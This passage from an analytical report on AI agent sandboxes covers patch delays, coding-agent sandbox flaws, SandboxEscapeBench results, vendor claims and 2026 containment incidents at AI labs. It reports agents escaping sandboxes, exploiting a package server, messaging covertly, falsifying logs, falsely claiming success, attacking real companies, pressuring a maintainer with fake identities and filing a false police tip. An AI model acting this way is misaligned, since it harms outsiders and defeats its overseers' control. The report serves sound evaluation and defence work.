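"No known attacks" can be weaker still, because an attack may leave no evidence. In April 2026, Daytona fixed a flaw that exposed customers' access keys to anyone with a command line in the same sandbox. It had no evidence of misuse, but it told customers on its Trust Center that an attacker's requests would look the same as normal ones, so it couldn't rule out an attack. It required affected customers to replace their keys.

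### How long fixes take to arrive

For runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, the fix and the announcement came out on the same day in almost every case. Their developers hold back the announcement until the fix is ready, so the same-day timing reflects good coordination but doesn't measure how quickly they repaired the flaws. gVisor's developers often release the fix first and publish the entry for the flaw much later, with gaps of 165 to 458 days for four recent flaws. Customers who updated promptly were protected early, but those who stayed on an old version had no public warning for up to 15 months.

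Most of the delay arises in the products. Their developers usually specify an exact engine version, which stays in use until someone changes it. arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for over 471 days, during which the engine had 12 new releases. The fix for a flaw that could expose host files had been available for only 90 of those days, and the fix for the potential escape for only seven.

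arrakis also appears to be dormant. Ecosyste.ms' *Arrakis*, a catalogue page for the project, records its last code change in June 2025, as of a check in January 2026. AI Engineer's *Arrakis* (2025) reports that its only founder has joined OpenAI. Its README still calls it "Secure by design", and a new user could install it without learning that updates have stopped.

The figure of 399 days for E2B is doubtful. According to the study, E2B adopted Firecracker 1.14.1 in April 2025, but Firecracker's developers did not release even version 1.13 until that August. The study's other figure, which doesn't depend on that date, is that the self-hosted version still lacked the fix for the PCI flaw 44 days after the fix was released. That delay could have exposed only users who had turned on the PCI transport.

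Customers who host E2B themselves can expect to wait longer for new Firecracker versions than those who use its cloud. Under its release instructions, E2B gives a new version to some users first, then to all of them, and changes the default in the open-source code last. The July 14 entry in E2B's *Changelog* (2026) mentions security patches to dependencies but doesn't name Firecracker, so it doesn't show that the default had changed.

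Daytona's result depends on how the customer installs it. The documented method uses Docker's own packages, which contain all the recent runc fixes. A customer who instead installed Ubuntu 24.04's standard runc package would lack the fixes for the three escapes of November 2025, because Ubuntu's maintainers judged those fixes too intrusive to add to the older version. In an earlier draft, Andronchik and Lokhmakov mistakenly assumed that Daytona used the Ubuntu package and concluded that it was unpatched.

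Outsiders can no longer repeat all of these checks. On June 11, 2026, Daytona closed the source code of its production system, arguing that AI can now search public code for serious flaws that once took a skilled researcher a long time to find. In October it published a white paper on its isolation and threat model. Closing the code may slow attackers, but customers now have to rely on Daytona's description and on the audits it chooses to share.

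gVisor and microsandbox were current in May. gVisor has no separate product version to fall behind, and microsandbox's developers usually update libkrun every one to three months. Even a current product can leave old sandboxes running, however. In notes for a November 2026 release, Ona (2026), which provides cloud environments for developers and agents, warned that the update would not patch existing virtual machines and snapshots. A customer who restores a saved sandbox may bring the old flaw back with it.

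### Why class did not predict patching or fuzzing

The class of isolation predicted some of the results. The microVMs leaked the least about the host, the container leaked the most, and all of the container engine's flaws were escapes. But the class did not predict patching, since arrakis had a strong class of boundary and the oldest engine, while Daytona had the weakest class and an up-to-date engine. An engine's design determines what its flaws can expose, but someone at each product has to keep doing the routine work of delivering fixes.

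Fuzzing depends on a similar decision by the engine's developers. Google runs syzkaller, a fuzzer for operating-system kernels, continuously against gVisor and publishes the results. Syzkaller is easier to use on gVisor than on a microVM engine because gVisor imitates the Linux system calls that syzkaller was built to test. Among the microVMs, Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing tests, while Firecracker and libkrun had no public ones. Andronchik and Lokhmakov acknowledge that Amazon may well fuzz Firecracker privately.

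The tests need to be run as well as written. One of Cloud Hypervisor's 18 tests covered the virtual disk code that contained its potential escape, but the project's automated checks only confirmed that the tests compiled. A security researcher from Qubes OS found the flaw by hand.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also examined five published flaws in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor and found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of them. Fuzzing may still be useful, because a flaw that a fuzzer finds early and the developers repair quietly may never get a CVE entry. The published flaws are therefore disproportionately the ones that fuzzing missed.

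Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that class mainly determines a set of properties that includes fuzzing, but their own findings contradict this. Their sample has five products, with only one in each of two classes, so neither conclusion can be very firm. But one counterexample is enough to show that a buyer can't assume a product is well patched because it is called a "microVM".

### Flaws in coding agents' own sandboxes

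The coding agents that developers run on their own computers have a shorter record. Most of their published flaws are in the code that decides what to confine and when, rather than in a kernel or hypervisor.

| Product and flaw | What users could expect | What failed | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, CVE-2025-59532 | Commands can write only in the folder where the user started | The sandbox could accept a folder chosen by the model as the writable one | 0.39.0 |
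| Anthropic's sandbox runtime, CVE-2025-66479 | With no approved domains, commands have no network | The sandbox did not enforce its network limits in that case | 0.0.16 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | A project's code doesn't run until the user trusts the project | The code could run before the user answered | 1.0.111 |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-21852 | A project can't send data out until the user trusts it | It could send out data, including the user's Anthropic access keys | 2.0.65 |
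| Cursor, CVE-2026-48124 | The sandbox limits what the agent's commands can do | Cursor ran a hook that the agent had written, outside the sandbox | 3.0.0 |

The Codex flaw let the confined agent influence the boundary of its own sandbox. The operating system enforced the policy Codex gave it, but that policy was wrong, so a stronger Seatbelt or Landlock would not have helped. Rashidi points out that both Claude Code flaws concern the time between opening an unfamiliar project and deciding to trust it. A sandbox for shell commands wouldn't necessarily cover what Claude Code itself does during that time.

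The Cursor flaw was one of a series that the company Pillar Security published in July 2026, covering Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, separates these flaws from that year's incidents at AI laboratories because the agent didn't have to break the sandbox in any of Pillar's cases. It wrote a file, such as a hook, a Git setting or an editor's task file, that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run. These weren't escapes in the strict sense, but they could harm the user as much as an escape could.

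### What an escape pays

Prizes for working attacks give a rough idea of how difficult different boundaries are to break. When Google opened its kvmCTF programme in 2024, it offered $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine running on Linux's KVM hypervisor. Microsoft has offered up to $250,000 for flaws in its Hyper-V hypervisor. At the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in 2025, competitors from STAR Labs earned $150,000 for an attack on VMware's ESXi hypervisor and $60,000 for an escape from Docker Desktop through a flaw in the Linux kernel.

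The 2026 contest added three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and according to Rashidi, competitors demonstrated flaws in all of them. One flaw in Codex earned $40,000, and several attempts on Codex and Claude Code used flaws that the companies already knew about. The organisers did not accept jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary or attacks that required the user to turn permissions off, so the winning attacks had to work against an agent in ordinary use. Across all categories, the contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws, or about $27,600 each.

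These prices put hypervisors above containers and containers above coding agents, as one would expect from their designs. But organisers set prizes in advance, partly according to how much they care about the target, so a prize four times as large doesn't mean the target is four times as hard to break. A successful entry is more informative, because it shows that someone thought the money and publicity were worth the work. An unclaimed prize could mean that the boundary is strong, that a private buyer pays more, or that nobody tried hard. Prices also go out of date. If AI has made flaws as much cheaper to find as Daytona believes, a $250,000 prize from 2024 now corresponds to a weaker boundary than it did then.

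## Tests in which AI agents try to get out

Prizes are only indirect evidence of how hard a boundary is to break. A more direct test is to put an AI agent in a sandbox, tell it to get out and count how often it succeeds. The count depends on the agent, the sandbox and the instructions, so readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released a public test called SandboxEscapeBench. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The agent starts with a command line inside a container, which runs inside a virtual machine. A file in the virtual machine, outside the container, holds a secret line of text called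 a flag. The agent succeeds only if it submits the exact text. An agent that gets out of the container is still inside the virtual machine, so it can't harm the researchers' own computers.

The researchers built 18 scenarios and deliberately planted a known weakness in each. Eight of the weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container more rights than it needs. The other ten are published flaws in the Linux kernel or in container software, including the 2019 runc flaw and Leaky Vessels. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the institute also keeps a private set of scenarios.

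The agent is told that it is in a container and must escape, but not which weakness to look for. It usually has full rights inside the container. It can connect to the internet but has no search tool, and nobody monitors it or tries to stop it. The threat model excludes hypervisor escapes, leaks through hardware and attempts to persuade the people running the test.

A security expert rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and two other experts who rated them independently largely agreed. Marchand and colleagues then ran nine models on the scenarios, five times each, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best.

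| Difficulty | Scenarios | Estimated time for a security professional | Success of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | High |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | High |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% of runs |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | None |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | None |

Overall, Opus 4.5 escaped in 49% of its runs (95% confidence interval 39% to 59%). Together with the figures for the harder scenarios, this implies that it escaped in almost every run at levels 1 and 2. Smaller models escaped much less often, with Claude Haiku 4.5 doing so in 18% of runs and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, in 16%.

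GPT-5 escaped in 50% of runs, but the newer GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27%. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent. A simpler possible explanation, based on their transcripts, is that GPT-5.2 gave up early. It stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and it often refused to continue without proof of authorization. Opus 4.5 never gave up early. When an agent stops trying, its failure provides almost no information about the sandbox.

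The researchers' own boundary also had gaps. During development, models found four unplanned ways to the flag, two of which used default login details left in the virtual machine. The researchers closed all four after discovering them by reading the transcripts, which a tester who only counted flags would not have done.

### Newer models and larger budgets

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost only about a dollar. Marchand and colleagues warn that an agent that never succeeds at one budget might still succeed at a larger one, because some weaknesses may take a minimum amount of work to exploit before any progress is visible.

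Soon after the release, four newer models attempted the scenarios with 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget. Each model had 90 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once in five tries, including those at levels 4 and 5.

| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs in which the agent had broken its own test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
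| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Mythos Preview escaped in 76 of its 90 runs (84%). In all of the other 14, it crashed the container or virtual machine while attempting an attack and could no longer run commands.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because, in real use, it would attract attention and end the agent's work. That makes sense for measuring escapes. But a crash that stopped the host from responding would still harm a customer with other programs running on it, so a sandbox that an agent can crash from inside has a different kind of weakness.

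The larger budget makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the models. The paper gives Opus 4.5's overall success rate as 49% in one place and 56% in another, without explaining the difference. If the higher figure came from a rerun with more tokens, the budget made only a modest difference and most of the gain came from the newer models.

The updated results don't cover later models such as Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.2. The public scenarios would be a poor way to compare those models with Mythos Preview, which can already solve all of them. AISI's private scenarios could be more informative, especially because working attacks on the public ones have been online for years and models may have learned them in training.

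### Skill at using a flaw

A success rate on SandboxEscapeBench is not the chance that an agent will escape from an ordinary container. That chance is roughly the product of two others:

P(escape) = P(the boundary has a flaw the agent can reach) × P(the agent finds and uses it, given that it is there)

Marchand and colleagues set the first factor to 1 by planting a weakness in every scenario, so they measure only the second. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison of five products mostly concerns the first. A buyer needs both kinds of evidence. An agent that scores 100% in Marchand and colleagues' scenarios could still fail to escape a well-configured, fully updated container, unless it could discover a new flaw. AISI reports that every escape in the original tests used a flaw or mistake that was already public.

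The results matter most for neglected sandboxes. Even the hardest scenarios have only a Basic attack potential under Common Criteria, because an expert needs at most two hours and no inside knowledge. Models can now do this work for a small sum. A product that has gone a year without an engine update, as arrakis had, is therefore exposed to any strong model with a command line inside it, if the model can reach one of the unfixed flaws. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the minimum and to put a container inside it as a further layer.

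### Edera's "zero escapes"

Edera sells software that runs each container in its own microVM on the Xen hypervisor. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* applies the 18 scenarios to this software under the headline "LLMs Escaped Docker 18 times. Zero Escapes on Edera." Edera's staff tried 14 of the scenarios on running machines. They judged the other four from the software's design, because those attacks need a kernel version or a component that Edera doesn't use.

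Edera classifies 16 scenarios as "blocked", one as "mitigated" and one as "exposed". The mitigated scenario is a kernel attack, and the company doesn't explain how "mitigated" differs from "blocked". The label may mean that the attack could damage the zone's kernel without reaching the host.

In the exposed scenario, the operator has shared the host's files with the container. Edera's staff could read and change files on the host, including one that holds password data. Marchand and colleagues define success as reading a file on the host, so they would count this as an escape. Edera leaves it out of the total because the operator gave the container access. That is a reasonable use of "escape", since the staff went through a permitted channel, the shared folder, and did not have to defeat the hypervisor.

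However, Edera counts the same scenario against Docker. It promises zero escapes "for a properly configured deployment", but a Docker container that met this condition would do just as well on the 18 scenarios, because correct configuration removes eight of the planted weaknesses and software updates remove the other ten. The figure of 18 escapes from Docker is also wrong for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the two models Edera names. Neither solved any of the five hardest scenarios in the original tests, so each escaped in at most 13.

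The test does support the narrower but still valuable claim that a separate kernel makes a sandbox more tolerant of mistakes. Edera turned on several dangerous settings at once, and only the shared folder let its staff reach the host. In an ordinary container, any one of several such settings can be enough for an escape. The claim also fits what happened to Daytona and E2B when Copy Fail became public.

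Edera sells a boundary enforced by a hypervisor, but none of the 18 scenarios in SandboxEscapeBench includes an attack designed to escape a hypervisor.

### What 18 failures can show

Suppose, generously, that Edera had recorded 18 independent attempts and no successes. If each attempt had the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 18 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)^18. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

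*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.153

If each attempt had more than about a 15% chance of success, a record with no successes would occur less than one time in 20. So even on favourable assumptions, the record is compatible with about one attempt in seven succeeding. Counting only what Edera tried on running machines raises this upper limit.

| What counts | Successes | Attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
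| All 18 scenarios, with the shared folder treated as no escape | 0 | 18 | 15% |
| Only the 14 that Edera's staff tried | 0 | 14 | 19% |
| The same 14, leaving out the shared folder | 0 | 13 | 21% |
| The same 14, with the shared folder as an escape | 1 | 14 | 30% |

A tester would need 299 failures in a row to bring the upper bound on the chance of escape per attempt below 1%. Even a chance that low would offer little protection against an agent that can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one escape and would cost $300 at a dollar each.

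The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, as if both were random draws from the same collection, but an adversary doesn't choose at random. Whether a method works against a particular version of a sandbox is often fixed, so an attack that works once may work every time. Suppose there are 1,000 possible methods and one works. A tester who picked 18 at random would miss it more than 98% of the time and record no escapes, while an attacker who knew which method worked would succeed on the first try.

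The average success rate across methods is therefore a poor measure of how safe the sandbox is against a skilled adversary. That safety depends on whether any method works and how much effort it takes to find. Running the same 18 scenarios a thousand times would reduce the statistical uncertainty about those scenarios, but the average would still be a poor measure of safety against such an adversary.

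Edera's second test is more relevant because the attacker could choose the method. The company gave Claude Opus 4.6 full rights inside a zone and access to Edera's architecture documents, and told it to read a flag on the host. Edera ruled out only shared host folders, and its staff answered the model's questions. Opus 4.6 worked for days and explored the zone's connections to the hypervisor in detail, but did not get out.

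This is reasonable evidence that Opus 4.6, working from those documents, couldn't easily find a flaw in that configuration. Edera doesn't report the number of attempts or tokens used, so the effort is hard to judge. Opus 4.6 also failed more than twice as often as Mythos Preview on SandboxEscapeBench, so the result may not apply to stronger models. Edera acknowledges that a hypervisor holds only until someone finds an unknown flaw in it. Its claim that such a boundary stopped the model would be easier to defend than "zero escapes", because it is limited to a specific adversary.

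### Two attacks on three setups

A sandbox can stop one kind of attack but have no defence against another. In *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (July 2026), Red Hat tested the same coding agent in three setups. The first used a microVM with no network filter. The second used OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, which restricts access to files and system calls and allows traffic only to approved addresses, but shares the host's kernel. The third ran OpenShell inside the microVM.

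| Attack | MicroVM only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the agent's secrets to an unapproved address | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy Fail, the Linux kernel flaw | Contained | Altered data in another container | Contained |

The microVM let the leak through because its policy allowed sending data over the network. OpenShell blocked the leak but couldn't stop an attack on the kernel it relied on. In Prasakis's terms, the microVM had a strong south boundary and an open north one, while OpenShell had the reverse.

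After each attempt at the kernel attack, Red Hat started a fresh container from the same image and checked whether a harmless marker file had changed. When only OpenShell protected the agent, the change had spread to the new container. Red Hat labels this result "HOST COMPROMISED", but the test showed only that one container could alter data used by another, not that it could take control of the host. Daytona's engineers had drawn the same distinction when they tested the flaw on their own service.

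Red Hat ran the commands for both attacks directly, without using an AI model, and assumed that planted text could get an agent to run them. This was a sensible way to test the boundary, since a model's refusal to run the commands would have hidden the weakness. But it means the results don't measure how often an agent would follow such text.

Red Hat picked one attack that the microVM wasn't designed to stop and one that OpenShell wasn't designed to stop, so the outcome was largely predictable. Red Hat also sells the microVM product and, before running the tests, had argued for combining it with OpenShell. The results confirm that the two mechanisms protect against different things, but they don't show that the combination would withstand other attacks. A patched kernel would have stopped Copy Fail in all three setups.

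### Ability and inclination

In SandboxEscapeBench, the researchers tell the agent to escape. A developer whose agent is fixing bugs will also want to know whether it would leave the sandbox without being asked. To test this, they can give the agent an ordinary task in a sandbox with an easy way out and see whether the agent leaves.

A model's tendency to escape can fall even as its abilities improve. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities but showed a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

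If a more skilled model escapes less often than earlier models did, it is most likely less inclined to escape. But to judge the remaining risk, a developer would also need to know how often it escaped and how many scenarios it was tested in.

Results of this kind describe the model, not the strength of a properly built sandbox. They are useful to a developer worried about an agent overstepping during ordinary work, but less reassuring about prompt injection, because planted instructions can give an agent a new reason to leave. For that threat, the developer needs to know how well the sandbox contains an agent that is trying to get out.

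A model's awareness of being tested would weaken the evidence further. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, it will escape more often in real use than in the test. A newer model could then escape less often in tests than an older one partly because it recognizes tests more often. A model might also escape more often in tests because it believes that nothing in the environment is real. It is hard to rule out either possibility from the escape rate alone.

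Unplanned breaches are a separate way to check whether an agent is inclined to get out. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

### What a test report has to state

A reader can't interpret "no escapes" without knowing what the tester tried. A report on a containment test should give at least the following:

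- **Model.** The report should name the exact version and any safeguards that were active. As Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, those two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. If Fable refused to attack a sandbox, the refusal would be evidence about the safeguards. The report should also include the instructions, because a model told to escape and a model told to fix a bug are taking different tests.
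- **Budget.** This covers tokens, time, tools and any help from people. GPT-5 solved no scenario at level 4 or 5 with 2.5 million tokens, which doesn't establish what it could do with 100 million.
- **Attempts.** The tester should give the number of runs and say how many ended in an escape, a refusal, an early stop or a crash. "Escaped in 84% of runs" and "solved every scenario at least once" are both true of Mythos Preview, and a defender facing an agent that can retry should pay more attention to the latter. The agent's own account is not enough. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed runs on SandboxEscapeBench.
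- **Configuration.** Readers need the version of the sandbox, its settings and every permitted channel, as well as the attacks that the test excluded. Edera's total depends on whether a shared host folder is part of the configuration.
- **Date.** Edera quotes the original SandboxEscapeBench paper as concluding that well-configured, up-to-date containers "remain appropriate isolation for current models". After testing Mythos Preview and the other newer models, Marchand and colleagues published a version that advises developers to treat "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. The models that prompted the update had all come out within two months of the original paper.

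## Containment failures at AI laboratories in 2026

In 2026, several laboratories found that agents had reached real companies, websites and people during evaluations, although nobody had told them to leave the test environment. Most of these evaluations measured hacking skill, so the laboratories had switched off safeguards that normally stop a model from attacking computers. The incidents therefore don't show how often a customer's coding agent would do the same, but readers can use them to compare what each laboratory said or assumed about an environment with what was true of it.

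### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Some of the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident overclaims in the section heading "Cybersecurity evaluations like ExploitGym were conducted in a secure environment". The same report shows that agents had been reaching the internet from OpenAI's research environment since May. The text under the heading mostly describes intentions. For example, some workloads "were intended to run without internet or tool access", and OpenAI "designed" the environment to get software packages from an internal server. These statements can be true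 even if the environment failed. OpenAI may have meant that it believed the environment was secure at the time, but the heading states as fact that it was secure.

The internal server ran Artifactory, which stores and distributes software packages. The agents' containers had no direct connection to the internet, but they could request packages from Artifactory, which could fetch things from outside. An agent that could make the server fetch something else would have internet access even if its container worked perfectly. The server was therefore part of the boundary, and "no internet access" could be true only if Artifactory blocked every improper request, however skilled the agent making it. Anderson had applied the same reasoning to programs that are allowed to skip a security check.

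Agents exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a file to the package server, the first known case |
| May 12 | Agents begin leaving messages for each other on the server |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time, an OpenAI team sees both the messages and forbidden internet access |
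| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights on the server |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents' traffic makes the server unavailable; responders discover the takeover and shut the server down |
| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume with a rebuilt server |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again, six minutes after midnight (UTC) |
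| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting ExploitGym down |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The sandbox's actual limits differed from its intended ones for at least 55 days, from May 26 to July 20. That period looks much shorter in the introduction to OpenAI's report, where OpenAI writes that agents got out "starting on July 8" and that it detected suspicious activity on July 19. Those dates fit the attack on Hugging Face, but someone who read only the introduction would miss six weeks of earlier internet access and two earlier alerts. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

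Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Agents that were supposed to be separate

OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from each other. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

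The agents needed only the ordinary permissions for installing packages to exchange messages through Artifactory, not a flaw in it. METR understands that Artifactory is not designed to keep its users' activity separate. In Lampson's terms, this was a storage channel. Putting the agents in separate containers could not close it, because they shared a server outside the containers.

METR's report is good evidence of how the agents behaved but poor evidence of how well OpenAI had built the sandbox, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside its scope. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could investigate and could redact confidential material. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material in about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR took no payment and states that OpenAI redacted nothing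 further that was important to METR's conclusions.

The two reports seem to disagree about whether the agents could falsify their records, though they may describe different logs. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors "ultimately see". METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which the record of a command was false. All the cases it noticed were small tests, though it could have missed better-hidden ones. Anyone who offers an agent's logs as evidence that it stayed inside its sandbox should therefore say whether the agent could have altered them.

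### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records on July 23. The next day it found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in test environments run by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company had noticed the connection.

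Here, the false containment claim was made to Claude, which led it to treat the real companies it found as parts of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed before the public registry removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

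Anthropic first dated the earliest incidents to April. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found some that its search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces it to the same partner and the same kind of mistake. At least some of Irregular's environments had therefore been open about six months before anyone found out. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the attacks.

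The assessment also revises Anthropic's explanation. In July, the company thought Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. By September, the company had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A written rule can influence a model, but this one lost much of its effect within a few turns, whereas a network block would have stayed in force for the whole run.

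### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's July report counts three incidents in six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed. Four of the six runs attacked the same company. Reviewers therefore found that Claude had broken into a real organisation in about one run in 23,500. This ratio does not measure the chance that a sandbox fails, or the chance that Claude attacks outsiders when it has the opportunity.

To estimate the second of these, Anthropic would have to count only runs with a live internet connection. It describes the 141,006 as runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", but doesn't say how many were connected. If only 1,000 were, the six runs would give a rate of 0.6%, 141 times the rate across all 141,006.

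The number of runs with a known attack also rose to seven when Anthropic found the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. The wider search lowered the ratio by a factor of about 3,000, to about one in 69 million, although the environments were just as open as before.

### Internet access by design

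Every run in AISI's incident had internet access, so its figures are easier to interpret. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, testers ran one type of hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, or about one in 12, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was the model in nine of those 10 runs.

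Much of the difference from Anthropic's ratio comes from which runs were counted. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. In some of AISI's runs, a prompt error also made the agent believe the task had no legitimate solution.

AISI had described its environment correctly. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and the agents had been given internet access so that they could download tools. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines. In the most serious case, an agent used invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

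The activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. This was the quickest of the three detections, although the alert came from general security monitoring and nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran.

AISI stresses that no model escaped its sandbox, which is correct in the strict sense of "escape". In Prasakis's terms, the south boundary held and protected AISI, but AISI had chosen to leave the north boundary open, which exposed outsiders. AISI says it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The decision was reasonable for the earlier models but became outdated even though the environment had not changed. According to Anthropic, open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at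 the time and no longer is.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server with a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that was meant to require a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

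Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It came across a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The police filed the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

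Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A list of forbidden actions leaves an agent free to do anything nobody thought to list, and the open web offers many such actions.

### Three kinds of failure

These incidents differ in what was enforcing the limit when it failed:

- **A boundary defeated.** A component was enforcing the limit, and the agent overcame it.
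- **A boundary never in place.** People believed that a limit existed, but nothing enforced it.
- **A permitted channel misused.** The operator had left a path open on purpose, and the agent used it for something the operator did not intend.

| Case | Kind of failure | What could have revealed it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internet access through the package server | Boundary defeated | A serious attempt by testers to attack the server |
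| OpenAI: messages between agents | Permitted channel misused | Checking whether one agent could read what another had written |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Boundary never in place | Trying to open an outside web page |
| AISI | Permitted channel misused | Asking what a newer model might do with open internet access |
| Anthropic: the police form | Permitted channel misused | Listing the actions allowed instead of those forbidden |
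| Anthropic: link-shortening services | Boundary defeated | Testing the limits of the web-fetching tool |

An earlier case also counts as a defeated boundary, although it was a planned test. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* reports that researchers told an early version of Mythos to try to escape its sandbox, and it did. It then posted details of its actions on public websites without being asked.

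The disclosures are probably incomplete, since each depends on someone having checked for a failure. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

The three kinds of failure need different remedies. A one-minute check would have exposed the problem at Irregular, whereas finding an unknown flaw in a package server can take experts weeks. A stronger sandbox does little about a misused channel. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required a microVM for all workloads in the affected research environment and removed Artifactory from that environment. The microVM addresses a real weakness, because two agents had gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. But it would not have stopped agents from reaching the internet through Artifactory, just as Red Hat's microVM did not stop secrets from leaking over an open network.

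### Careless engineering or a limit of sandboxing

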